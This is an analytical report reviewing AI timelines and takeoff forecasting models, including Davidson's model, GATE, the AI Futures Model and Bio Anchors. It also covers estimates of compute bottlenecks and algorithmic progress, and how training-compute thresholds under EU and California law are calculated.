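Tom Davidson published the Full Takeoff Model in 2023 through the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, and Epoch AI built a public calculator for it. According to the calculator's *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the model estimates when AI could do all cognitive work and how much earlier it could do 20% of that work. Users can change the assumptions about investment, hardware, software and automation.

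Two inputs matter especially. One is the effective compute needed to train an AI that could do everything, for which Davidson's median was 10<sup>36</sup> FLOP with 2022 algorithms. The other is the gap in effective compute between 20% and 100% automation, which he put at a factor of about 10,000. If effective compute kept growing at the model's original starting rate of about 2.5-fold a year, crossing that gap would take ten years. In the model it takes far less time, because partly automated research and rising investment speed up that growth. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that explained the forecast to general readers, gives the result as about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within a year after that.

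When the AI Futures Project cited the shift in this model's median from about 2040 to about 2030, it did not list the inputs behind it. But an outside analyst had published an update early in 2025 that produces roughly the same shift. The analyst made two changes:

| Input | Davidson's value | Updated value | Date of full automation with this change alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in effective compute | About 2.5-fold | About 12-fold | Late 2034 |
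| Effective compute needed for full automation | 10<sup>36</sup> FLOP | 2 × 10<sup>32</sup> FLOP | 2032 |

With both changes, the central run reaches full automation in late 2028. The analyst gives a summary figure of about 2030, which also reflects a conservative scenario that ends in 2035 and an aggressive one that ends in 2026.

The new growth rate corrects Davidson's, since Epoch's data showed that compute and algorithms were both improving much faster than he had assumed. The new estimate of the effective compute needed for full automation is closer to a guess. The analyst assumed that the AIs of late 2024 could do 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, put their effective compute at about 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, and used Davidson's own estimates of the automation gap to calculate the requirement for 100%. The analyst acknowledged that the 2.5% was hard to ground in data and also tried 1% and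 10%. Updating only the growth rates gives a date in late 2034, about halfway between the old forecast and the new one.

The starting date of 2040 seems to come from a single run with Davidson's best-guess inputs. The calculator's Monte Carlo simulation has a median of 2045, and its aggressive version, which centres on a training requirement of 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP, has a median of 2033. Users could therefore move the date by more than a decade before anyone corrected any errors.

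Kannegieter, by contrast, reviewed Davidson's report and offered five arguments for later dates, which Davidson encouraged Kannegieter to publish. One of the suggested changes adds five years to the best-guess run.

These were reviews of the inputs and reasoning. The analyst who updated the model did not change its equations. Because the calculator was awkward for fine adjustments, the analyst worked out the year-by-year scenarios in spreadsheets, which omit most of the feedback loops. No independent audit of the calculator's code seems to exist.

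### GATE

Epoch AI released its own model, *GATE* (2025), in March 2025. It adds the rest of the economy to the loop. As AI does more work, output grows, and some of the extra output pays for more chips and research. Users can change how much AI and human work depend on each other, the returns to research, the limits of hardware, the cost of adding capital quickly, and how much compute full automation requires. The paper presents the model as a way for policymakers to explore scenarios.

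According to the AI Futures Project, GATE reaches human-level AI across all tasks in 2034 with its median settings. Davidson's model gives the same year when only its growth rates are updated. This match is weak confirmation, because both models derive the date from the compute needed to train such an AI and use similar equations for software progress. The AI Futures Project also notes that neither model's developers claim that it describes well what happens after AI has fully automated AI research, although both models produce numbers for that period.

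It is unclear whether anybody outside Epoch has audited GATE's code, and moving the settings in the public version does not check it.

### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced its AI 2027 models with a new model, released as an interactive website with an explanation of the equations and a sensitivity analysis. The new model treats coding as a separate skill from "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. The developers expect research taste to drive most of the acceleration once AI has automated coding.

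The developers' view of that acceleration had changed a great deal in eight months. In the AI 2027 takeoff model, each doubling of the speed-up from AI research took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the new model's median case, if research taste alone improves and compute stays fixed, each doubling takes 1.2 times as long. The ratio is

2<sup>β/m − 1</sup>

Here β equals 1 − φ and measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and m is the number of times research taste doubles each time effective compute doubles. The median values are 0.315 for β and 0.248 for m, which gives 2<sup>0.27</sup> ≈ 1.2. If m were about 27% higher, the doublings would stop getting longer. In 38% of the simulations, the doublings get shorter.

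Most of this reversal came from a new way of estimating how fast research taste improves, and the developers had not found a coding error that explained it. Nobody has measured AI research taste over a long period, so the new estimate relies on an analogy with how quickly AIs have passed through the human range on other skills.

Outsiders have tested the model mainly through its website. One early user changed how much easier each doubling of the time horizon gets, and found that takeoff, the time from automated coding to superintelligence, grew from 2.7 years to more than four. This looked wrong because the developers had said that time horizons mattered only before coding was automated. One developer suspected that the change had lengthened takeoff by delaying automated coding, since the model assumes compute grows more slowly in later years. To check, he changed a different input to delay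 automated coding to the same date, around the end of 2039. Takeoff again lasted four years and two months. He added that the original setting could also affect takeoff by changing the slope of the automation curve. The test explained most of the odd result, but it could not show that the rest of the program was correct.

In January 2026 the developers also fixed a problem in two charts that compared the new model with the old one. The correction moved the arrival of the superhuman coder slightly later and made takeoff a bit slower. Lifland also allows for mistakes that nobody has found yet. His version of the model gave a median of late 2030 for fully automated coding, but his own forecast was mid-2032, mainly because there might be errors and omissions and training data might run short.

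About three months after the release, AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's forecast had moved in the opposite direction, with his median for automated coding going from late 2029 to mid-2028. Two people who built the same model can disagree by several years because each supplies his own inputs.

### Eight parameters instead of 33

The closest thing to an independent rebuild is METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). Its author, Thomas Kwa, found the AI Futures Model hard to understand and too dependent on time horizons. He kept the basic loop but reduced the parameters from 33 to eight:

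dS/dt = (L/(1 − f))<sup>α</sup> × C<sup>ζ</sup> × S<sup>1−β</sup>

S is software efficiency, L is human labour, C is compute and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so if AI does half of all research tasks, the human workforce is effectively twice as large. As effective compute grows, f rises along an S-shaped curve but never reaches 100%.

Extra AI labour has a limited effect on research output in this equation. When f rises from 50% to 99%, effective labour grows 50-fold. With α at 0.2, which is within Kwa's range, research output grows only by a factor of 50<sup>0.2</sup> ≈ 2.2. Much of the rest of the growth in his forecast comes from a rapidly expanding supply of chips.

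Kwa left out full automation, a separate measure of research taste, and superexponential growth in time horizons, all of which tend to make forecasts earlier. In the median run, AI still automates 99% of AI research in 2032. A high β and a slow rise in f delay this date the most. Raising β to 0.9 moves it to about 2034, and Kwa found that it moves past 2036 only if both inputs are unfavourable.

This is useful evidence that the AI Futures Model's early dates do not depend on its most elaborate parts, but weaker evidence that the dates are right. Kwa spent about 15 hours on his version, took many inputs from existing timelines models and conversations, and assumed compute growth similar to the AI Futures Project's. If the shared growth equation is wrong, both models are wrong. He also doubts that anyone could test his version against past data, because AI did so little AI research before 2025.

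The rebuild also does not check the original program, because Kwa wrote a different model instead of reproducing it. No independent audit of the AI Futures Model's code seems to have appeared.

### Whether scarce compute holds research back

Researchers need chips to test their ideas. If AI suddenly provided a hundred times more research labour but no more chips, would progress speed up greatly, or would most of the new researchers wait for chips?

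Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily labour can replace compute in research. A high value means extra labour can largely make up for a shortage of compute, perhaps through better-designed experiments. A value below 1 means compute becomes a bottleneck. If labour and compute start at equal levels and have equal weights, a hundredfold increase in labour alone multiplies research effort by about 30 when σ is 2, by 10 when σ is 1, and by just under 2 when σ is 0.5. In the last case, even unlimited labour could only double research effort.

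Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the choices of four companies: OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Between 2014 and 2024, compute became much cheaper relative to staff. If companies responded by buying a lot more compute per employee, the two are probably good substitutes. Whitfill and Wu fitted two versions of this relationship to the same 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

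| | Chips matter | Frontier-size experiments matter |
|---|---|---|
| What researchers need | Research compute | Research compute divided by the compute used to train a leading model |
| Estimate of σ | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Standard error | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| Meaning | Labour can replace compute | Labour can hardly replace compute at all |
| Condition for a software explosion | φ + λ above 1 | φ above 1 |

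The second estimate of σ is negative, which is impossible in the theory, but it is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The two estimates differ because training runs grew so quickly. A chip-hour became cheaper, but an experiment close to the size of a leading model became more expensive. Companies bought more compute per employee as its price fell, which makes compute look like a substitute for labour, but they may have done so only because each useful experiment required more compute.

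In the accelerating case above, φ is 0.2 and λ is 1. With the first estimate of σ, progress explodes because φ + λ is 1.2, which is greater than 1. With the second, progress fades because φ alone would have to exceed 1. Neither equation contains an error that could explain the difference.

There are reasonable arguments for each version. Whitfill and Wu consider their data better suited to the first. But they note that if it were correct, adding training compute to the regression should not change the estimate, and doing so changed the estimate completely. The second version fits the plausible idea that a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, but its data are especially poor. Whitfill and Wu had one press report on how OpenAI divided its computing budget in 2024, and from it they assumed that every company always spent a third as much compute on research as on training.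 This assumption makes the number of frontier-size experiments constant. Training compute also appears on both sides of the regression, which probably helps explain why it accounts for 98% of the variation.

Later evidence contradicts the assumed ratio. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. If the true ratio had always been nine to one, the estimates of σ would stay the same, because a constant factor affects only the intercept, but they would change if the ratio had varied over time.

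A smaller discrepancy is that the years the paper lists for the four companies add up to 25 observations, not 27. Whitfill has posted the main data file and promised full replication files, so an outsider could probably find the two extra rows quickly. Whitfill and Wu's robustness checks, which included dropping 2024, did not change the sign of either result. Because they tested each equation separately, the checks could not show which one to believe.

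Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, now describe the findings as inconclusive, which is fair given that they rest on 27 rough observations.

### Nine per cent against fifteen

Cunningham and colleagues ask how much more research a company gets done when its AI improves, instead of estimating σ. In a note published by METR (2026), two of them explain that they avoid the term "recursive self-improvement" because some people use it for any feedback from AI to AI research, and others only for research without humans. The group instead looks for "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning progress that speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as staff and chips.

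Their condition multiplies three numbers, and the product must exceed 1:

- the return to research, r, which they put at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both grown about threefold a year
- the gain in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many AI benchmarks
- the gain in the index from better algorithms, about 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of efficiency

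With r at 1, the research gain per point has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%, for the loop to sustain itself. The paper estimates the actual gain from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. The index had risen 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero. The sixteenth root of 4 is 1.09, so each point raised productivity by about 9%. On these figures, the loop cannot yet sustain itself.

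The result is sensitive to inputs that the paper itself lists. Replacing one figure at a time gives:

| Calibration | Gain needed per point | Estimated gain per point |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 15% | 9% |
| Algorithms improve tenfold a year, not threefold | 7% | 9% |
| Staff make up only a third of research inputs | 15% | 3% |

The tenfold rate is one of several published estimates of algorithmic progress, and the loop already passes the test at that rate. The last row uses an estimate that staff account for about a third of the cost of developing a model, so making staff four times as productive increases total research effort much less than fourfold. The authors think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they expect the gain per point to grow as AIs improve. METR's note calls the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and says that an extended and rapid acceleration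 remains possible.

Even a loop that passes the test might not keep going. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process a hundred times more efficient cuts the total cost roughly in half, and further gains barely reduce it. Progress could therefore speed up for a while and then stall. It could also speed up mainly in work that is easy to check, such as optimising code, while other abilities improve more slowly.

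### What code checks leave open

Whitfill and Wu's two regressions, run correctly, should give 2.58 and −0.10. A code audit could find a mistyped formula or explain the two extra observations, and either might matter. But it could not show whether AI researchers need more chips or more frontier-size experiments, which depends on how research works.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest ways to test whether compute is a bottleneck. A company could randomly assign research teams different amounts of staff and compute and compare their progress. This would be expensive, so it could use AI agents in place of some of the staff. An even cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the people, twice the compute, or both. If doubling the people helps little unless compute doubles as well, that would be evidence for a bottleneck.

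They also ask companies to publish how much they spend on running AIs for research, because they found no public data on this. OpenAI came closest in July 2026, when it reported that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. That could mean a rise from 0.01% to 1%, which would hardly affect the growth equation, or from 0.5% to 50%, which would change it greatly.

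## Recalculating training compute and algorithmic progress

AI companies have become less open about the compute they use to train each model, so outsiders have to estimate it. These estimates matter legally because the EU and California impose duties on developers who train models with more than a fixed amount of compute.

### Two formulas

The simpler method is the formula that the Chinchilla replicators used to work out token counts, C ≈ 6ND, for a model with N parameters and D training tokens. For every token, the model does about two operations per parameter to make its prediction (a multiplication and an addition). Training then takes about four more per parameter to work out how to adjust the model. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training compute was

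6 × (4.05 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (1.56 × 10<sup>13</sup>) ≈ 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP

Epoch AI gives the same figure in its list of large models. That figure is almost four times the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold in the EU's AI Act and a little over a third of the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold in SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI.

The other method multiplies the number of chips by the training time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they reach in practice (utilisation). Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) puts the peak speed of an Nvidia H100 chip at 990 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, and assumes utilisation of 20% to 60%. On those figures, 10,000 chips running for 100 days would do between 1.7 and 5.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The peak speed doubles with 8-bit numbers, so an outsider who guesses the wrong number format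 will be off by a factor of two even if the other inputs are correct.

The parameter formula is more precise when a company publishes both inputs, but it is easy to misapply to a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. A model with 600 billion parameters that uses 40 billion per token and trains on 15 trillion tokens would take 3.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train, which is below the EU threshold. Counting all 600 billion parameters would give 5.4 × 10<sup>25</sup>, well above it. *Training compute thresholds*, a collection of studies on the AI Act, discusses this difficulty with complex architectures and the need for standard methods. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines for the Act include an annex on both ways of estimating compute.

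### Models near the line

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP poses systemic risk. A provider can contest this by showing that the model's capabilities do not present such a risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). Providers must notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of reaching the threshold (WilmerHale, *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025) and keep records of how they estimated the compute.

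For Llama 3.1 405B, an error of a factor of two or three would not change the result under EU law. For several other models on Epoch AI's list, which dates from about mid-2025, it would:

| Model | Estimate (FLOP) | Basis of the estimate | What could move it across a line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection-2.5 | 1.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Developer's comparison with GPT-4 | Taking the comparison literally gives 8.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
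| Mistral Large | 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Training cost and a cloud company's prices | An overestimate of 10% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Benchmark scores | An overestimate by a factor of 1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Parameters and tokens | An overestimate by a factor of 3.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | Comparison with other models | Epoch AI's range of 0.5 to 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> includes California's line |

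The list has 33 models at or above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and 22 more that Epoch AI could not rule out. Six of the 33 have estimates between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup>. According to Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*, a provider's own estimate has to be accurate to within 30%. An estimate 30% too low would put all six below 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

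When a company publishes neither set of inputs, Epoch AI estimates training compute from benchmark scores. It tested this method on models whose compute it knew by hiding each model's true figure and estimating it. The average error was a factor of 2.2. Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese model, used 7.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, but the method gave 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>, wrongly placing it above the EU threshold. The estimate for a Llama 3 model also fell on the wrong side of the threshold when Epoch AI hid the whole Llama 3 family. The method is also likely to overestimate the compute of newer models, because better algorithms let them reach the same scores with less of it.

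### How lawmakers chose the numbers

No forecasting model seems to have determined any of these thresholds. California's 10<sup>26</sup> matches the figure in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. No known AI model had reached that figure at the time, and the first to do so in Epoch AI's data was Grok-3, in February 2025. The EU's 10<sup>25</sup> is just below the estimated training compute of GPT-4, the leading model when negotiators agreed on the Act in late 2023.

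The EU also has a lower compute threshold for deciding whether a model counts as general-purpose. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) shows that the Commission raised it from 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in a working paper to 10<sup>23</sup> in the final guidelines of July 2025. WilmerHale links 10<sup>23</sup> to generative models with about one billion parameters. By the 6ND formula, a model that small would need 17 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold, more than Meta used for a model 405 times larger. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP corresponds to about 29 billion parameters. The one-billion figure therefore describes only very small models with extremely long training. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* quotes the Commission calling compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities".

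Quantitative models can help show how long a compute threshold will stay useful, although they were not used to set the thresholds. Epoch AI's forecast, which an official at the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology supported, first estimates each year's largest training run from spending, chip performance per dollar and training time. It then assumes that the training compute of the year's other AI models is distributed below that run as it was from 2010 to 2024, and counts how many models exceed a given threshold. In the median scenario, 10 models exceed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027, 80 by 2028 and 235 by 2030.

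| Scenario | Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | Models above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 528 |

The top of the range needs conditions that Epoch AI considers unlikely. Training alone would use about 700 gigawatts in 2030, while Epoch AI expects all AI to use around 100 gigawatts that year. An earlier draft of the median scenario also implied too much power, so the forecasters cut the cost of its largest cluster from about $300 billion to $200 billion.

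All these counts cover only "notable" models, such as highly cited or record-setting ones, and versions built on the same training run count as one model. These restrictions make little difference near the frontier but a lot far below it. Of at least 324 models above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, only 84 were notable and had a specific compute estimate. Epoch AI also found that replacing the historical pattern with that of a single unusual year could change the counts by up to a factor of two.

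No outsider seems to have recalculated this forecast. Other forecasters have counted models above the same thresholds, but they also start from Epoch AI's dataset.

A fixed compute threshold will cover more models as companies spend more on training. But as algorithms improve, models below it will become more capable. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, then in three years a developer could match today's 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP model with about 4.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. The eight-month figure comes from a model, and outsiders have tested it more thoroughly than any threshold forecast.

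### A halving time from old test results

The figure comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected published test results for over 400 language models from 2012 to 2023, added some of their own, and had enough information to use 231. They then fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula in which both terms also shrink with time:

L = (A/N<sup>α</sup>) × e<sup>−at</sup> + (B/D<sup>β</sup>) × e<sup>−bt</sup>

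Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and a and b measure how fast better algorithms reduce the loss. Most versions leave out the constant E because it could not be estimated from the data. The ratio b/β converts a year of progress into an equivalent amount of extra data. If b is 0.042 and β is 0.04, a year of progress cuts the data term by about 4%, and a developer with unchanged algorithms would need 2.8 times as much data for the same cut. At that rate, the data needed to reach a given loss halves every eight months.

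The parameter term works the same way. Because compute is roughly 6ND, the two growth rates add up to the growth rate of effective compute. Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions of the formula by how well each predicted results left out of the fit.

The preferred version gave a halving time of 8.4 months in the March 2024 preprint, but 6.1 months in Ho and colleagues' conference paper later that year. Pooling the versions gave 7.5 months, with an interval from 1.7 to 22.5. The abstract gives roughly the same range as a 90% interval and the main text as a 95% one, and the chart labels appear to swap the two medians. These discrepancies don't change the conclusion that progress was fast and very hard to measure, but they leave several possible values for a reader who needs an exact input for another model.

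A halving time of 7.5 months implies a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency from 2014 to 2023. Ho and colleagues warned against relying on that number. They never observed even a 10,000-fold gain in their data, and they suspected that some innovations help large models more than small ones.

### Better algorithms or more data?

The fit assumes that everyone has equally good algorithms in a given year. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) points out that this assumption is false and could bias the result. A company with unusually good algorithms might need less data to release a leading model. Companies with more data would then tend to have worse algorithms, so extra data would look less useful than it is, and the fit would underestimate β and overestimate progress. The bias could also go the other way if the companies with the most data have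 the best engineers.

Some evidence suggests overestimation. Experiments that keep the algorithm fixed, including the Chinchilla refit, put β at about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues estimated about 0.04. In the example above, replacing 0.04 with 0.37 makes a year of progress worth only 12% more data, and the halving time becomes about six years. Whitfill calls the ninefold difference a first-pass estimate and warns that the two values of β could differ for many other reasons.

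Under Whitfill's formulas, the bias would account for the whole gap only if a company with ten times as much data as another in the same year used it about eight times less efficiently. Differences in algorithms alone seem unlikely to produce such a large effect. Differences in data might explain some of it, since a small set of clean text that resembles the test can help far more per token than a huge collection of web pages.

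Whitfill also simulated the problem using the real dates and dataset sizes from Ho and colleagues' data. With true progress set at 45% a year, the fitted estimate was 93% when data and hidden algorithm quality had a correlation of −0.5, and 16.5% when the correlation was +0.5. These results depend on Whitfill's assumption about how much algorithms vary, so they show that the bias can be large but don't measure its actual size.

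Anson Ho, the original paper's first author, called this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. He added that Whitfill had also found a bug in the paper's code, though fixing it hardly changed the numbers. The bias could matter far more than the bug, and no code check would have caught it.

### Training the old designs again

Whitfill recommended experiments, in which the researcher assigns the algorithms. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues ran such experiments for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They trained small language models with and without innovations from the period and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss.

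They compared a modern Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with an older Transformer that lacked several improvements made since 2017. They also trained an LSTM, the leading design before Transformers. Most single improvements saved less than half the compute. Together, the changes since the LSTM made training 7.9 times as efficient, whereas multiplying their separate effects would have predicted 21.7 times. Adding generous estimates from other studies for mixture-of-experts designs, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens raises the total to about 76, less than 1% of 22,000.

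Gundlach and colleagues then trained each design at a range of sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale. They fitted the loss above an assumed minimum of 1.9 to a power law:

L − 1.9 = A × C<sup>−α</sup>

For the LSTM, A is 39.7 and α is 0.067. For the older Transformer, A is 74.9 and α is 0.089. To match a Transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM therefore needs about C<sup>0.328</sup>/13,000 times as much. The printed coefficients give:

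| Transformer's training compute | Extra compute an LSTM needs |
|---|---|
| 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP | 14 times |
| 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP | 29 times |
| 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP | 280 times |
| 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP (the paper's 2023 level) | 1,400 times |

Gundlach and colleagues get about 1,300 for the last row, and rounding in the printed coefficients can explain the difference. Multiplying by 2.6 for improvements that help equally at every scale gives their total of 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, they attribute 88% of that total to scale-dependent changes.

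Only the top of this table is close to the scale of the experiments. The largest Transformer trained had 29 million parameters and saw 40 tokens per parameter, which is about 2 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP by the 6ND formula. The 2023 figure is an extrapolation to 65,000 times as much compute. If the gap between the two exponents is up to 25% larger or smaller, and the curves still match the measurements at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, the total ranges from 485 to 35,860. The statistical margin on each exponent is at most 0.001, but it doesn't account for the possibility that an LSTM could be tuned better.

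### Checking the comparison

Gundlach and colleagues report that their total of 3,360 is within a factor of 6.5 of the earlier estimate of 22,000. But their total covers eleven years, from 2012, while the earlier estimate covers nine, from 2014. An eight-month halving time implies growth of 2.8-fold a year. At that rate, the earlier estimate would reach about 93,000 over eleven years, or about 28 times their total.

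The two methods' estimates differ even more for the Transformer. Ho and colleagues' fit gives it an 8.4-fold gain at 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP (90% interval 4.2 to 19.5). The experiments, extrapolated to about the same scale, give a 352-fold gain for the move from LSTMs to early Transformers. (Gundlach and colleagues quote the earlier paper's figure as 60, but that seems to come from a machine translation study that the earlier paper cites.) Two methods can therefore produce similar annual growth rates while attributing the progress to very different sources.

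Gundlach and colleagues also used the erroneous Chinchilla coefficients that DeepMind printed in 2022 to separate the Transformer's gain from the gain of switching to Chinchilla's balance of model size and data. They got a 3.7-fold gain from the switch. With the coefficients from the 2024 refit, that gain is about 2.4-fold. The total gain stays the same because the Transformer's share rises to compensate.

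In his reply, Ho accepts that scale-dependent gains probably explain part of the measured progress, but he objects to extrapolating over five orders of magnitude and to relying on a single paper. He thinks better data explains much of the rest, and cites DistilBERT, a small model that learned from the outputs of a larger one, BERT. DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's abilities with 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT. He also notes that AI kept improving over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which scale-dependent algorithms cannot easily explain.

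### From threefold to sixtyfold a year

Ho's own best guess is now faster than his paper's estimate, at about tenfold a year with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. It includes gains from the later stages of training, which the paper left out. Other estimates vary widely:

- *The Price of Progress* (2025) infers about threefold a year from the falling price of using open models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware.
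- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* compares the training compute of successive models that reach the same score on a benchmark index. Its headline figure is a weighted average with subjective weights, and the median in Ho's summary of the work is 16-fold.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that the threefold price estimate, Ho and colleagues' original result and a guess of fourfold by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, all imply halving times of six to eight months. This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because Ho and colleagues' result describes the compute needed to predict text, the threefold estimate describes prices, and Amodei's figure is only a guess.

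The sixtyfold figure also has problems. A commenter on the LessWrong copy, *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, argued that it is too high because developers increasingly tune models to benchmarks, though they also thought the threefold figure was too low. The estimate relies on Epoch AI's figures for training compute, some of which Epoch AI inferred from benchmark scores. If any of those are in the sample, the calculation is partly circular. Small samples can also produce absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and did about as well with a fifth of the compute. Extrapolating from that pair alone gives progress of 5<sup>12</sup>, or 244 million-fold, a year.

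The choice matters for takeoff models because the self-improvement loop in Cunningham and colleagues' calculation fails its test at threefold a year and passes at tenfold. It is also unclear whether any single rate is the right input. Gundlach and colleagues show that if companies train mixture-of-experts Transformers with ever more compute, without inventing anything new, progress is about 63% a year measured against an LSTM but zero measured against an ordinary Transformer, because the mixture-of-experts design is always about twice as efficient as the ordinary one.

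### What small experiments miss

Controlled training experiments can separate the effects of changes that happened at the same time. Companies adopted better algorithms while also buying more chips and collecting more data, and refitting their published results cannot fully separate these effects. An experimenter can make one change at a time or combine several, which is how Gundlach and colleagues found that the gains do not simply multiply.

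But their experiments did not test better data or reinforcement learning, two areas where much recent progress may have occurred. Some techniques may also be worthless in a model with 29 million parameters but essential in one a thousand times larger. Finally, Transformers have been tuned for years at every scale, while LSTMs have not. A better-tuned LSTM might scale better, which would shrink the extrapolated gain.

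The code is public, and the final experiments took three days on eight older Nvidia chips, so an outsider could repeat them cheaply. Repeating them at 10<sup>19</sup> or 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP would cost far more but would test the extrapolation. At 10<sup>20</sup>, the fitted curves predict that an LSTM needs about 280 times as much compute as the older Transformer. If the true figure were closer to 30, the Transformer's advantage would have stopped growing just beyond the scale of the original experiments.

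The answer would also matter to regulators. If efficiency gains depend on scale, limits on compute would slow algorithmic progress as well, and small developers would have gained much less from it than the headline rates suggest. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of only about 20-fold at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP. If the gains come mostly from better data, a model well below a legal compute threshold could catch up with those above it much sooner.

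## Comparing earlier forecasts with what happened

An outsider can check a forecast's code on the day it appears but has to wait to learn whether its inputs were right. That wait is often much shorter than the period the forecast covers. A model's prediction of human-level AI in 2050, for example, depends on an assumed rate at which computing gets cheaper. A few years of prices are enough to test that assumption, which can't be tested by rerunning the original program.

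Whether a forecast comes true is weak evidence of the quality of the model's code. Correcting the AI 2027 timelines model moved its median for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029. Its authors now expect AI to surpass human AI researchers in 2027. If they are right, the faulty version will, by luck, have been closer than the corrected one.

One outcome is also a weak test of a probability distribution. The same corrections cut the estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. Someone who initially trusts the two versions equally should give the faulty version 65% if the superhuman coder arrives by then (odds of 55 to 30), and the corrected version 61% if it doesn't (odds of 70 to 45).

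### How Bio Anchors arrived at a date

Several inputs to Ajeya Cotra's Bio Anchors, from 2020, can now be compared with what happened. *Biological Anchors*, a review from the time on Astral Codex Ten, describes the first steps. Cotra estimated how much computation a human brain does, then how much compute it would take to train a neural network that does as much with 2020 algorithms.

She made several such estimates, called "anchors". Some differed in how far ahead the AI would have to plan, from seconds to years. The largest was the computation done by all animal brains over evolutionary history. She took a weighted average of the anchors, then projected how fast companies would raise their spending, hardware would get cheaper and better algorithms would reduce the compute needed. The forecast date is when a company can first afford the training run. Her median date was in the early 2050s.

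A simplified version shows which inputs matter. GPT-3, the most advanced AI of 2020, took about 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to train, and the gap to the requirement was roughly twelve orders of magnitude. If effective compute grows by a factor g every year, crossing that gap takes

12 / log<sub>10</sub>(g) years

At 3.6-fold growth a year, it would take about 22 years to reach the requirement. A tenfold error in the requirement changes this estimate by less than two years, but growth of 10.7-fold a year would shorten it to 12 years. Cotra's own date was later than the 22-year estimate because she did not assume that spending would keep growing at the same rate for decades.

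### The objections and the error

Many reviewers criticized the anchors. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, thought the whole method was unsound because some new approach to AI would make the compute estimates irrelevant. A discussion of *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors* focused on whether a forecaster should assign probabilities to anchors that contradict one another.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander's 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, reports that keeping only the most plausible anchor, instead of weighting several, barely changes the result. Alexander also argues that the kind of shift Yudkowsky expected has not happened yet, though Yudkowsky was right that AI would probably come before 2050.

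The serious error was in the forecast of algorithmic progress. Cotra assumed a gain of about 30% a year, and the later estimate that Alexander uses is 200%. She had warned readers that she spent less time on this input than on any other main one. Her main source was a study of image classifiers in which the compute needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months, a gain of 68% a year. She lengthened the halving time because she expected slower progress on transformative AI than on a narrow benchmark.

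The simplified calculation separates her adjustment from the choice of source:

| Growth rates used | Growth in effective compute | Wait from 2020 |
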